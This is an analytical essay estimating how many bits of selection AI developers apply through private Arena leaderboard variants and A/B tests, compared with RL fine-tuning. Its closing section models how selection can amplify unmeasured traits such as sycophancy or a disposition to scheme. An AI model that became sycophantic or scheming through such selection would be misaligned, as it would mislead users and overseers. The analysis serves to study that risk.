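According to Mudd and colleagues, shrinkage with a well-chosen estimate of τ corrects for the selection when a firm tests many different changes and launches the winners, but the firm needs a further correction if it tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the runs that passed. A developer that resubmits one checkpoint under new names until it gets a good score also needs the further correction.

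Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. They distinguish three quantities:

- the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's measured score minus its own true score
- the global winner's curse, which is the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best option
- regret, which is the true score of the best option minus that of the winner

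In the example of 27 variants with a σ of five points and 1,000 votes each, the winner's measured lead is 24 points, its true lead is 4, and the best variant's true lead is 10. The selective curse is the winner's measured lead minus its own true lead, which is 20 points. The global curse is the winner's measured lead minus the best variant's true lead, which is 14 points. The regret is the best variant's true lead minus the winner's, which is 6 points, and it always equals the selective curse minus the global curse.

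In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. When the options were nearly equal, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which works much like the cross-validation estimator that Chou and colleagues used at Netflix. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score did best, because luck had added little to the winner's score. Picking the option with the highest measured score, using all the data, gave the lowest regret. So if each variant has about the same amount of data, a developer can choose by raw scores and correct the winner's score afterwards.

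### From a measured lead to bits

Measured leads need shrinking before they are converted into bits, because bits grow with the square of the lead, so overstating a lead by half more than doubles the estimate. With a σ of five points, the measured lead of 24 points is 4.8 standard deviations, which would convert to about 17 bits. That is impossible for a choice among 27 variants. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the measured scores, 12 points, gives a more plausible 2.9 bits, but this still counts luck as quality. Shrinking the lead to 4.1 points and then dividing by the σ of five gives 0.5 bits.

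The result is only as accurate as the estimate of σ. A developer can measure the lead itself without estimating σ by picking a variant at random from the whole pool before testing, then collecting fresh votes for that variant and the winner. The difference between their new ratings is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true lead over an average variant. But with 3,000 fresh votes each, the difference has a standard error of nine points, so measuring a four-point lead this way would require averaging over many selection rounds.

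## How many variants developers screen in a year

After accounting for noise, a large leaderboard round applies roughly one or two bits of selection to real quality, and an A/B rollout applies a fraction of a bit. The total for a year depends on how often a developer makes these choices and how many variants it compares each time. Public evidence on both is patchy. Some sources count private tests, some count finished models, and others count all experiments without separating out those that compare models.

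### Private tests on Arena

The most detailed count comes from Singh and colleagues, who collected about 5,800 random battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their developers. On the main board, they found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google, nearly all Gemini models. Amazon also tested many. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments. The start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

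Meta also had 16 private variants on the board for models that can read images, for a total of 43. If Meta picked one model from all 43, it applied at most log₂ 43, or 5.4 bits. If it picked a separate winner on each board, the limit is log₂ 27 + log₂ 16, or 8.75 bits. Singh and colleagues call their count very conservative because it leaves out Arena's other specialized boards, such as those for coding. Their sample could also be missing variants that appeared in only a few battles.

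Arena's own figures cover all developers together. In April 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, reported more than 300 pre-release evaluations. It had begun evaluating models for developers in March 2024, according to its later introduction to the site, so the pace was about 260 a year. The total includes image generators and other models besides chatbots. Meta's 43 variants from one quarter would be about a seventh of the 300.

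In January 2026 LMArena counted more than 400 new model evaluations since the previous May, or about 640 a year. The count includes both public and private models, so it doesn't show how much private testing had grown. If the 42 developers in the audit by Singh and colleagues shared 640 evaluations equally, each would have about 15, but private testing in that audit was very uneven.

News reports occasionally identify a single test. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit". One codename isn't enough to tell how many other variants OpenAI tested alongside it.

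Developers also test unreleased models elsewhere. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Arena's rival Design Arena reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, mostly from contracts with leading AI developers, which pay for private evaluations among other things. Other models appear without a name on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The Chinese technology site 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), lists three from early 2026 whose makers later came forward:

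- Pony Alpha, an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5
- Hunter Alpha, an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro
- Elephant Alpha, which turned out to be Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash

These OpenRouter tests probably add few bits. Each offered the public only one model, so the developer could at most decide whether to release it. The developers also seem to have wanted publicity as well as feedback, since a mysterious free model attracts programmers who might ignore a new release from a company they barely know. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the test applied no selection.

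### Arena's rules and its paid service

In 2025, Singh and colleagues described testing many variants in parallel as an unstated policy that only some developers knew about. Arena's April 2026 rules make the practice official and open it to every developer. The rules set no limit on the number of variants, although Arena's systems may impose one.

The basic procedure has hardly changed since LMSYS (2024) described it in March 2024. At that time, the developer received a private report and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Developers can withdraw only unreleased models partway through a test, because Arena will not pause or stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

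The 2026 rules also let a developer launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere. The developer must confirm in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference.

There are enough votes to test far more variants than have been counted. LMArena reported more than two million votes a month when it launched its paid service in September 2025. Arena reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so at most about 1.6 million of those votes could involve an unreleased one. At 3,000 votes per variant, that would be enough to test about 530 variants a month, ten times the monthly rate of all evaluations in 2025. The practical maximum is lower because Arena shows new and leading public models more often than others, but a shortage of votes probably isn't what limits the number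 of variants tested.

The paid service, AI Evaluations, gives developers detailed analysis of users' votes, samples of the underlying data and a guaranteed delivery date. It covers both unreleased and public models. OpenAI, Google and xAI use Arena's evaluations to improve their models, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, which put annualized revenue above $30 million in December 2025. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue had passed $100 million by late June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

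Customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, so revenue that more than triples in half a year suggests more testing. How much more is unclear, because customers may also have bought more expensive analyses or evaluations of public models. The effect on selection depends on what they bought. Tripling a developer's variants from ten to 30 in each round would raise the limit per round only from 3.3 to 4.9 bits, while holding three times as many rounds would triple its yearly limit.

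### Releases as a clue to the number of rounds

Developers can choose among variants at each release, and Arena's changelog records when new models join its boards. From November 2025 to October 2026, it lists 12 Claude models from Anthropic, about 19 language models from OpenAI, and 10 from Google (eight Gemini and two Gemma). These counts include each model size separately but exclude entries that differ only in a reasoning setting or the use of web search.

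Some developers put a series of dated versions on the public boards. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 appeared in six versions, with labels from 1022 to 0110. If the labels are dates, Baidu produced a new version about every 16 days. Amazon's experimental Nova chat model appeared in five versions dated from October 2025 to February 2026, about a month apart. At these rates, a developer that chose among several variants for each new version would run 12 to 23 rounds of selection a year.

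Singh and colleagues point out that Google took first place on 14 November 2024 with one experimental Gemini model, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November, and regained it a day later with another Gemini model. They infer that Google was testing several variants at once, because a week is too short to develop a new model.

A developer's releases usually belong to several product lines, and selection in one line may have little effect on another. Anthropic's 12 models were six versions of Opus, three of Sonnet, two of Fable and one of Haiku. If Anthropic had chosen each from ten variants, the limit for the whole company would be 40 bits, but only 20 would apply to the Opus line. The other 20 would affect Opus only if Anthropic carried over data or training recipes from its other models.

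### Live tests of models, prompts and buttons

An A/B test belongs in the total only if its arms use different variants, meaning different weights or different standing instructions. Many tests at AI companies compare something else. Scofield and Lumbard (2023), in *How top AI companies are using Statsig to build their products*, describe what customers of Statsig, a company that sells testing software, were trying out:

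- The most common test changed the model behind a feature.
- Tests of prompts were also very popular, including prompts that asked for a sincere, informative or funny tone.
- Other tests changed settings such as the maximum length of an answer.
- A surprising number had nothing to do with AI and tried larger buttons or new sample questions in the chat box.

Only some tests of models count as a developer selecting among its own variants. Scofield and Lumbard's example compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An app company running such a test chooses which finished OpenAI model its users get, but it doesn't decide which variants OpenAI releases. If OpenAI ran the same kind of test on two candidates for the next ChatGPT model, the test would count in full.

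Statsig's software sorts tests into "layers", for example one for the model, one for the prompt and one for the interface. A user can be in only one test per layer but in several layers at once. A company can therefore run many tests on the same people, but tests within the model layer must split the users between them.

Statsig (2025) reported that the number of experiments and feature gates on its platform had grown 2.5 times in a year. A feature gate is a switch that controls who gets a feature, so not every gate is a comparison. Statsig names OpenAI, Cursor and Character AI among its customers, but its totals cover thousands of companies. OpenAI valued the software enough to buy the company, as announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025).

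Statsig's marketing offers customers room to grow to "hundreds of concurrent experiments", which is a starting point for a rough yearly figure for the largest products. If a company runs 200 experiments at a time and each lasts two weeks, it runs 5,200 a year. If one fifth of them compare models, prompts or model settings, about 1,000 count as selection among variants. Both the 200 and the one fifth are guesses.

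Developers test new weights much less often, as Meta's eight deployed versions for its AI characters suggest. A developer that tests each major release on users before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, might run one or two dozen such tests a year. If it ran many more tests than that, most would have to be of prompts and settings, which are easy to change.

### A year's total for one developer

The bits of selection from each round add up when each round introduces new variants and the next builds on the winner. The yearly limit for leaderboards is therefore the number of rounds times log₂ N, where N is the number of variants compared in each round. For A/B tests, the yearly limit is the number of tests times the entropy of each launch decision, which is 0.72 bits if one test in five ends in a launch.

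A cautious developer might run one five-variant leaderboard round each quarter and no live tests of models. That comes to 4 × log₂ 5 = 4 × 2.32, or about 9 bits of selection a year.

For a busier developer, 12 rounds a year fits the release counts. Google's count of ten variants is a better guide to the size of a typical developer's round than 27, even though it covers a whole quarter. Testing 27 in every round would make 324 private variants a year, more than Arena had tested for all developers by April 2025. Twelve rounds of ten give 12 × 3.32, or about 40 bits, and 100 A/B tests add 72, for a total of 112 bits.

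In the high case, a developer matches Meta's 27 variants every month, which gives 12 × 4.75, or 57 bits. The developer also runs 1,000 A/B tests of models, prompts and settings, which add 722 bits, for a total of 779 bits.

The grouping of variants matters more than their number. Three hundred variants in a single pool supply at most log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, which is less than the cautious developer gets from 20 variants in four rounds. The same 300 would supply up to 100 bits in 30 rounds of ten, or 139 in 60 rounds of five.

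Singh and colleagues propose a cap of perhaps three variants per developer at any one time. This would lower the limit for a single round from 4.75 bits, with 27 variants, to 1.58 bits. But a developer could test 27 variants in nine successive batches of three, deriving each batch from the previous winner, and reach 14 bits. Batches of three supply the most bits per variant. The cap would reduce selection only if the developer had no time to build new variants between batches, which is likely shortly before a launch.

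### What noise leaves of the total

If votes measured quality perfectly, one leaderboard round would apply 0.98 bits of selection to true quality with five variants, 1.7 bits with ten and 2.9 bits with 27. When votes are noisy, each figure is multiplied by the reliability of the scores, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 in the earlier examples.

If one in five A/B-tested variants is a real improvement, a test with 80% power provides 0.40 bits of information about whether a variant works, and a test with 20% power provides 0.05 bits.

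| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rounds × variants | 4 × 5 | 12 × 10 | 12 × 27 |
| A/B tests of variants | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leaderboard limit (bits) | 9 | 40 | 57 |
| A/B limit (bits) | 0 | 72 | 722 |
| Total before noise (bits) | 9 | 112 | 779 |
| Leaderboard bits after noise | 0.7–2.8 | 3–15 | 6–25 |
| A/B bits after noise | 0 | 5–40 | 50–400 |
| Total after noise (bits) | 1–3 | 8–55 | 55–425 |

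For a large developer that uses both methods, the middle range of 8 to 55 bits a year seems the most reasonable estimate. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that all the variants in a round are independent, that every winner feeds into the next model, and that votes and usage metrics favor the same traits. If they favor different traits, some of the selection cancels out.

The top of the high range also requires a very large number of users. With four million users per arm, the number needed for 80% power in the earlier example, a thousand week-long two-arm tests would take eight billion user-weeks, or about 154 million users every week for a year. That is almost a third of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025. A company could reduce the number needed by putting the same people into a model test and a prompt test at once, but few products are close to this size.

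A smaller company can't make up for this by running more tests. Suppose it sets aside two million users each week to compare variants, with the same typical effects as before, and always ships whichever scores better.

| Tests per week | Users per arm | Tests per year | Bits per test | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 52 | 0.29 | 15 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 520 | 0.052 | 27 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,200 | 0.0058 | 30 |

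Running ten tests a week instead of one nearly doubles the bits of selection per year, but running a hundred instead of ten adds only three bits. Once noise dominates, the bits from a test are proportional to its number of users, so dividing the same users among more tests leaves the total unchanged. The number of users then limits the total, here to about 30 bits a year.

Leaderboard rounds also have an efficient size once noise is included. If every variant gets the same number of votes, rounds of about five yield the most bits about quality per variant, roughly 0.2 with perfect votes. Rounds of 27 yield about half that. Testing 27 variants together gave Meta a better winner from that one round than a round of five would have, but fewer bits per variant.

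### The inputs that matter most

The number of A/B tests that compare variants affects the total more than any other input. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds 650 bits before accounting for noise, while raising the number of leaderboard rounds from 12 to 24 adds 40 and raising the variants per round from 10 to 27 adds only 17. Once noise is accounted for, the power of the tests matters almost as much as their number, because a test with 80% power carries eight times as many bits as one with 20%.

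The success rate has a smaller effect. If a third of the 100 tests in the middle case ended in a launch, their limit would be 92 bits instead of 72. If 95% ended in a launch, as might happen when a company deploys new checkpoints almost automatically, the limit would be 29 bits. A company that made such a choice every day would still accumulate about 105 bits a year before accounting for noise, but these routine checks mostly reject broken checkpoints and do little to favour one style of behaviour over another.

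Arena's published totals don't show how many private variants each developer tested in 2026, or how those variants were divided into rounds. Statsig's totals don't separate OpenAI's tests from other customers', or model tests from tests of interface elements such as buttons. Either breakdown would narrow the range considerably.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every private variant, with no option to withdraw it. They propose this for fairness, but it would also supply two of the missing inputs. The number of scores would give N, and their spread, after subtracting the known noise in the votes, would show how much the variants really differ.

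## How the total compares with reinforcement learning fine-tuning

In the middle case for a large developer, a year of leaderboard rounds and A/B tests applies at most 112 bits of selection, and noise reduces that to between 8 and 55 bits. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning also favours whatever scores well, but it makes many small changes to one model's weights, so there is no pool of variants to count. Its strength can instead be measured by the information in the rewards, the size of the change in the weights, or the shift in the model's answers. RL can be thousands of times stronger than a year of selection when measured by the information in the rewards, but may be only about twice as strong when measured by the change in the weights.

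### Information in the rewards

If each episode ends in a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p, the reward carries at most H(p) bits, where H is the same entropy that limits a yes-or-no launch decision. At a pass rate of 50%, H(p) is one bit, so a million episodes supply up to 1,000,000 bits. At 1%, almost every episode ends in an expected failure, so H(p) is only 0.081 bits and a million episodes supply up to 81,000 bits.

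The total is just as low at a pass rate of 99%, so a task provides little information once the model almost always solves it. Developers get the most information from tasks that the model solves about half the time.

Common RL algorithms waste some of these bits. They give the model several attempts at each problem and compare each attempt's score with the group's average, so a group in which every attempt fails doesn't update the model. With 16 attempts per problem and a pass rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 85% of groups.

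*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this kind of count to real training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits. Both totals would be lower if the pass rate was far from 50%.

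Even millions of bits are few for the amount of computing power RL uses. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares RL with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model predicts existing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token supplies up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about three bits later. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single bit, and more than a million on long tasks. For the same computing power, RL on these long tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining. The essay adds that these amounts of information are upper limits, and that a bit about success at a task is often worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment.

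Selection among variants gets even fewer bits from each answer than RL does. If 27 variants receive 1,000 votes each, the developer collects 27,000 votes and applies at most 4.75 bits of selection, or one bit for every 5,700 votes. The developer averages each variant's votes into one rating, then uses the ratings only to pick the highest-rated variant. RL uses each reward separately to make one particular answer more or less likely.

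Some rewards carry more information than a pass or a fail. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and a reward stored as a 16-bit number can carry up to 16, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026). These higher limits are relevant to chat models, because developers often grade their answers on a scale. But Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

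Reward bits and selection bits can measure the same thing, namely information about what the evaluator wants. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows this for selection. Let V be the evaluator's rule for scoring answers, C the set of N candidates, K the number of the chosen candidate and C_K the candidate itself. Then

I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

Here I is mutual information, the same measure that bounds the winner's curse. Once all the candidates are known, K determines which model won, so the winning model can't contain more information about the rule than K does. If a researcher trains eight models with random rewards and keeps the one that scores best on real answers, the choice adds at most three bits of information about which answers are right.

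This limit covers only the choice of a winner. If a developer studies all 27 ratings, notices that friendlier variants did better, and changes the next training recipe to match, it has used more information than the identity of the winner. The yearly total does not include that extra information.

The RL limit is probably a larger overestimate of what a model learns than the selection limit is. If a thousand episodes all reward the same habit, such as putting the final answer where the grader expects it, we count as many as a thousand bits even though the model has learned only one habit.

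### The size of the learned change

We can set a tighter limit by counting the bits needed to record what training changed. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights, which would take billions of bits to record, but experiments with adapters show that most of that capacity is unnecessary. An adapter is a small set of new numbers that modifies a model while its original weights stay fixed.

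The standard kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and training changes only B and A. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. Their shared narrow dimension is the *rank*. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row.

Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as fine-tuning all the weights. A larger experiment with another model gave a similar result, and the adapted models learned to backtrack and check their own work. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had seen enough data.

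The count of reward bits predicts this. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, almost ten times the 320,000 bits in the rewards, so it has ample room for all the information they contain. Imitation supplies information with every token, so it fills a small adapter much sooner.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, works in four steps:

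1. Find the main directions in which each weight matrix of the pretrained model acts, using a standard decomposition.
2. Define a few fixed random ways of mixing those directions.
3. Train only the numbers that set the strength of each mixture.
4. Share these numbers among many matrices, or all of them.

Training 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The smallest adapter, a single 16-bit parameter, raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

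The size of the gain depends on the baseline. A table elsewhere in the paper lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, a gain of less than four points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters (208 bits) and to 53.2% with 196 (3,136 bits). Fine-tuning all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so 208 bits achieved about two thirds of the full gain.

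The first two counts can be far apart, as they are in the GSM8K run. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 episodes. If the pass rate rose from 76% to 91% during training, the rewards carried roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits. The adapter could store at most 208 bits, less than 1% of that amount.

Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can succeed with so little because its signal is clean. Features that help an answer pass consistently occur with high rewards, while irrelevant features average out over many attempts. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish the parts of an example that matter from the rest, so it trains the model to store all of them. With 13 parameters, it reached only 83%. The cleaner signal also explains how RL can improve a model quickly despite supplying so little information per token. The reward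 directly measures success at the task, while most of the information from pretraining has little to do with any one task.

### What the 208 bits leave out

The 208 bits do not contain the ability to solve word problems. Fine-tuning needs so few bits because it only sets 13 parameters in a model that pretraining has already built, and the decomposition of the model's weights determines much of what those parameters do. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge, and training may have changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

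The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to perform equally well, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's makers had pretrained their models on data that improves mathematics. The 208-bit result is therefore probably a favourable case.

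Designing the adapter also involved some selection. For each adapter size, the researchers tried seven learning rates (settings for how large each training step is) and kept the best, which adds at most 2.8 bits. They also chose the number of directions after comparing several options. These choices add far fewer bits than the adapter holds. The fixed directions contain no information from the rewards, so leaving them out of the count is reasonable, but the method would fail without them.

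All these tests used mathematics, and Morris and colleagues warn that results may differ for science or creative writing. But for a narrow skill the model nearly has, 208 bits is close to the 112-bit limit on a year of selection.

### How far a few bits of selection can go

The comparison means little unless the bits from selection can improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026) test this directly in *Neural Thickets*. They made 5,000 variants of a pretrained model by adding small random changes to its weights, scored each variant on 200 problems and kept the best. They describe this as essentially best-of-N among weights instead of answers.

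Keeping the best of 5,000 variants takes log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits. On GSM8K, this choice raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 67.9%. Keeping the best 50 variants and having them vote on each answer raised it to 76.4%. There are about 2^400 ways to pick 50 variants out of 5,000, so that choice can take up to 400 bits. The 50-variant vote matched or beat standard RL algorithms in most tests with the same training computation. However, the RL-trained models gave only one answer per question, and voting improved them as well.

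Random changes work because large pretrained models have many good variants close by. For a model with half a billion weights, almost no randomly changed variant did as well as the original on GSM8K. For a model with 32 billion, 64% of the variants did at least as well. Picking a variant from that 64% takes 0.64 bits. An adapter's size is only an upper limit on the bits needed to learn a skill, because when many settings of the adapter work, finding one of them takes fewer bits than storing it.

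Part of the improvement is superficial. For a Qwen model with three billion weights, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from problems it had already solved, but in a format the grader rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added random biases to the model's scores for possible next tokens instead of changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing the weights. The good variants may therefore differ from the original only in which tokens they tend to favour.

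Noise can erase the benefit of selection. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) picked the best of 1,000 random variants, which is about 10 bits of selection. On GSM8K, the winners averaged 66.1%, compared with 61.5% for the original model. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, they averaged 39.8%, compared with 41.0% for the original. In a separate GSM8K search, the top candidates' scores on the 200 selection problems ranged from about 80% to 88%, but their accuracy on new problems stayed near 68%, so the eight-point spread was due to the winner's curse.

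Selection also takes many answers per bit. Scoring 5,000 variants on 200 problems takes a million answers and yields 12.3 bits if the developer keeps one variant. The same million answers, used as RL episodes with a 50% pass rate, could supply a million bits.

Leaderboard selection probably improves a model less per bit than these searches do. Gan and Isola found that the variants were mostly specialists, and a change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. Arena's voters ask about many kinds of tasks, so a specialist's gains and losses would partly cancel in its rating.

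### The shift in each answer

The third count is the KL divergence between the answers of the trained model and those of the starting model. The classic study is by Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. They optimized answers for the score of one reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, and judged the results with a larger reward model that stood in for people. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's score followed

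best-of-N: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β ln d)

with different constants α and β for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, as the answers begin to exploit errors in the first reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that RL needed much more KL than best-of-N, which picks the best of N answers, to achieve the same improvement. Aminian and colleagues cite later work in which best-of-N often beat RL at a given KL. A bit of KL from RL therefore produces less improvement, on average, than a bit from best-of-N. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by the score being optimized instead of by KL.

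A more recent study asks how much KL a developer can put to good use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training on human preferences as a choice among random candidates whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move K nats from the starting model. They prove that

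gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all the answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum gives the familiar square-root rule. The second means that extra KL is useless if there is too little data to guide it.

The largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts from Arena. If comparisons for one prompt give no information about the others, p is 1/1,000 and the second term is ln 601, or 6.4 nats. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, p is 1 and the term is 13.3 nats. The useful KL is therefore at most 9 to 19 bits per answer. The comparisons could carry up to 300,000 bits, but the useful KL grows only with the logarithm of their number. The predicted growth with the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measurements.

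These 9 to 19 bits aren't directly comparable to the 8 to 55 bits that a year of selection applies after accounting for noise, although the ranges overlap. The KL figure is for a single answer, while the selection figure is for the whole model.

RL shifts every answer, so 9 bits per answer add up to 9,000 bits over 1,000 questions. A developer chooses among 27 variants only once, so that choice supplies at most 4.75 bits in total. The ratio of RL bits to selection bits therefore grows with the number of answers we count, and no single ratio is correct.

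### A like-for-like comparison of answers

We can compare leaderboard and A/B selection with reinforcement learning fine-tuning by measuring how much each improves a single answer. If we rank the old model's possible answers to a prompt from worst to best, a new answer at the 70th percentile beats 70% of them. The new model's win rate against the old is therefore the average percentile of its answers.

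The smallest KL that achieves a given win rate comes from making each answer more likely in proportion to e^(βu), where u is its percentile. For small β, the win rate rises above one half by δ = β/12, and the KL is β²/24 nats. Substituting gives

KL ≈ 6δ² nats per answer

The middle case has 12 leaderboard rounds of ten variants each. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of five points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, a round's winner is about 3.2 points better than the average variant. If all 12 gains carry over and add up, the year's total is 38 points, and users would prefer the result 55% of the time. That win rate requires at least 0.026 bits per answer. With a standard deviation of ten points and 3,000 votes per variant, the total is 156 points, the win rate is 71% and the minimum is 0.41 bits per answer (calculated without the small-β shortcut).

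Suppose, for example, that RL fine-tuning makes users prefer the new model's answers 80% of the time. If voters agree on which answers are better, this requires a KL divergence of at least 0.89 bits per answer, which is 2 to 35 times the figure for a year of leaderboard selection. Actual RL uses more than this minimum because some of its changes don't improve the score.

### Which ratio to use

The table compares RL with a year of selection in the middle case. It uses the 112-bit upper limit rather than the 8 to 55 bits that remain after noise, because the first three RL figures are also upper limits.

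| Count | RL (bits) | A year of selection (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from a million episodes, 50% pass rate | 1,000,000 | 112 | 8,900 |
| Rewards from a million episodes, 1% pass rate | 81,000 | 112 | 720 |
| Size of a 13-parameter adapter | 208 | 112 | 1.9 |
| Minimum KL per answer, leaderboard rounds only | 0.89 | 0.026–0.41 | 2–35 |

The reward count is the fair way to compare how much each process could learn about what evaluators reward, because both totals are upper limits on the same quantity. By this count, RL is ahead by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Even in the high case of 779 bits of selection a year, a million episodes of RL would be ahead by a factor of about 1,300 at a 50% pass rate and 100 at 1%. A million episodes is also a modest amount of training, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million.

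The adapter count suits the different question of whether selection applies enough bits to bring out a narrow skill that a pretrained model almost has. It probably does, if suitable variants are in the pool. But a ratio of 1.9 doesn't mean selection could achieve half of what RL does. A developer trying variants at random would need about 2^208 of them to find one exact 208-bit setting. RL can reach such a setting because each step builds on the previous one. Selection can compete with RL only when many different settings would work.

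The per-answer comparison is the fair one for judging how different the released model will seem to users. It is also the least certain, because it depends on how much the variants differ and whether gains from successive rounds accumulate.

### Votes as training data

Developers can also train on leaderboard data, as Singh and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. They fine-tuned a Cohere model with seven billion weights in three runs, using the same procedure but different proportions of data from Arena battles. The rest of the data covered instructions, mathematics, code and several languages. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples in total.

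The three models answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, showed whether the gains extended beyond Arena.

| Arena data in the mix | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

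Raising the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 204 Elo points. Picking the best of 27 variants whose scores have a standard deviation of five points would gain ten points, even with perfect measurement. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of training, because the starting model was weak and had seen no Arena data in fine-tuning. A leading chatbot would have less to gain. But the researchers didn't tune the training, and they consider the result a conservative estimate. The MMLU scores fell slightly, so the improvement seems specific to the kind of prompts Arena users write.

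Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts in a December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer could also benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by adjusting its other data to match the topics Arena users ask about.

These gains come from gradient training, not selection, but one Arena test can contribute to both. When Singh and colleagues submitted three variants to Arena instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Choosing the best of three variants applies at most 1.58 bits of selection, but the collected prompts can supply thousands of training examples, and the model learns from every token in them.

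## What these bits can do to a trait that nobody measures

A selection round can change traits that the comparison doesn't measure, such as sycophancy or a disposition to scheme. How much a trait changes depends on how common it is among the variants and whether it helps a variant score well.

### Traits that a variant either has or lacks

Suppose each new variant has a certain trait with probability p, independently of the others. The developer can release a variant with the trait only if the pool contains at least one. All N variants lack it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

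P(winner has the trait) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For p = 1% and N = 27, the middle expression gives 24% and Np gives 27%. A round of log₂ N bits can therefore multiply a trait's frequency by at most N, which is one doubling per bit.

The winner's chance of having the trait reaches the 24% limit only if variants with the trait always beat those without it. If the trait is unrelated to the score, the chance is 1%, the same as for a variant picked at random.

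Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact formula that covers the cases in between. They apply it to single answers, but the mathematics is the same for whole models. If U is the score percentile, from 0 to 1, of a variant that has the trait, their result can be written as

P(winner has the trait) = Np · (average of U^(N−1))

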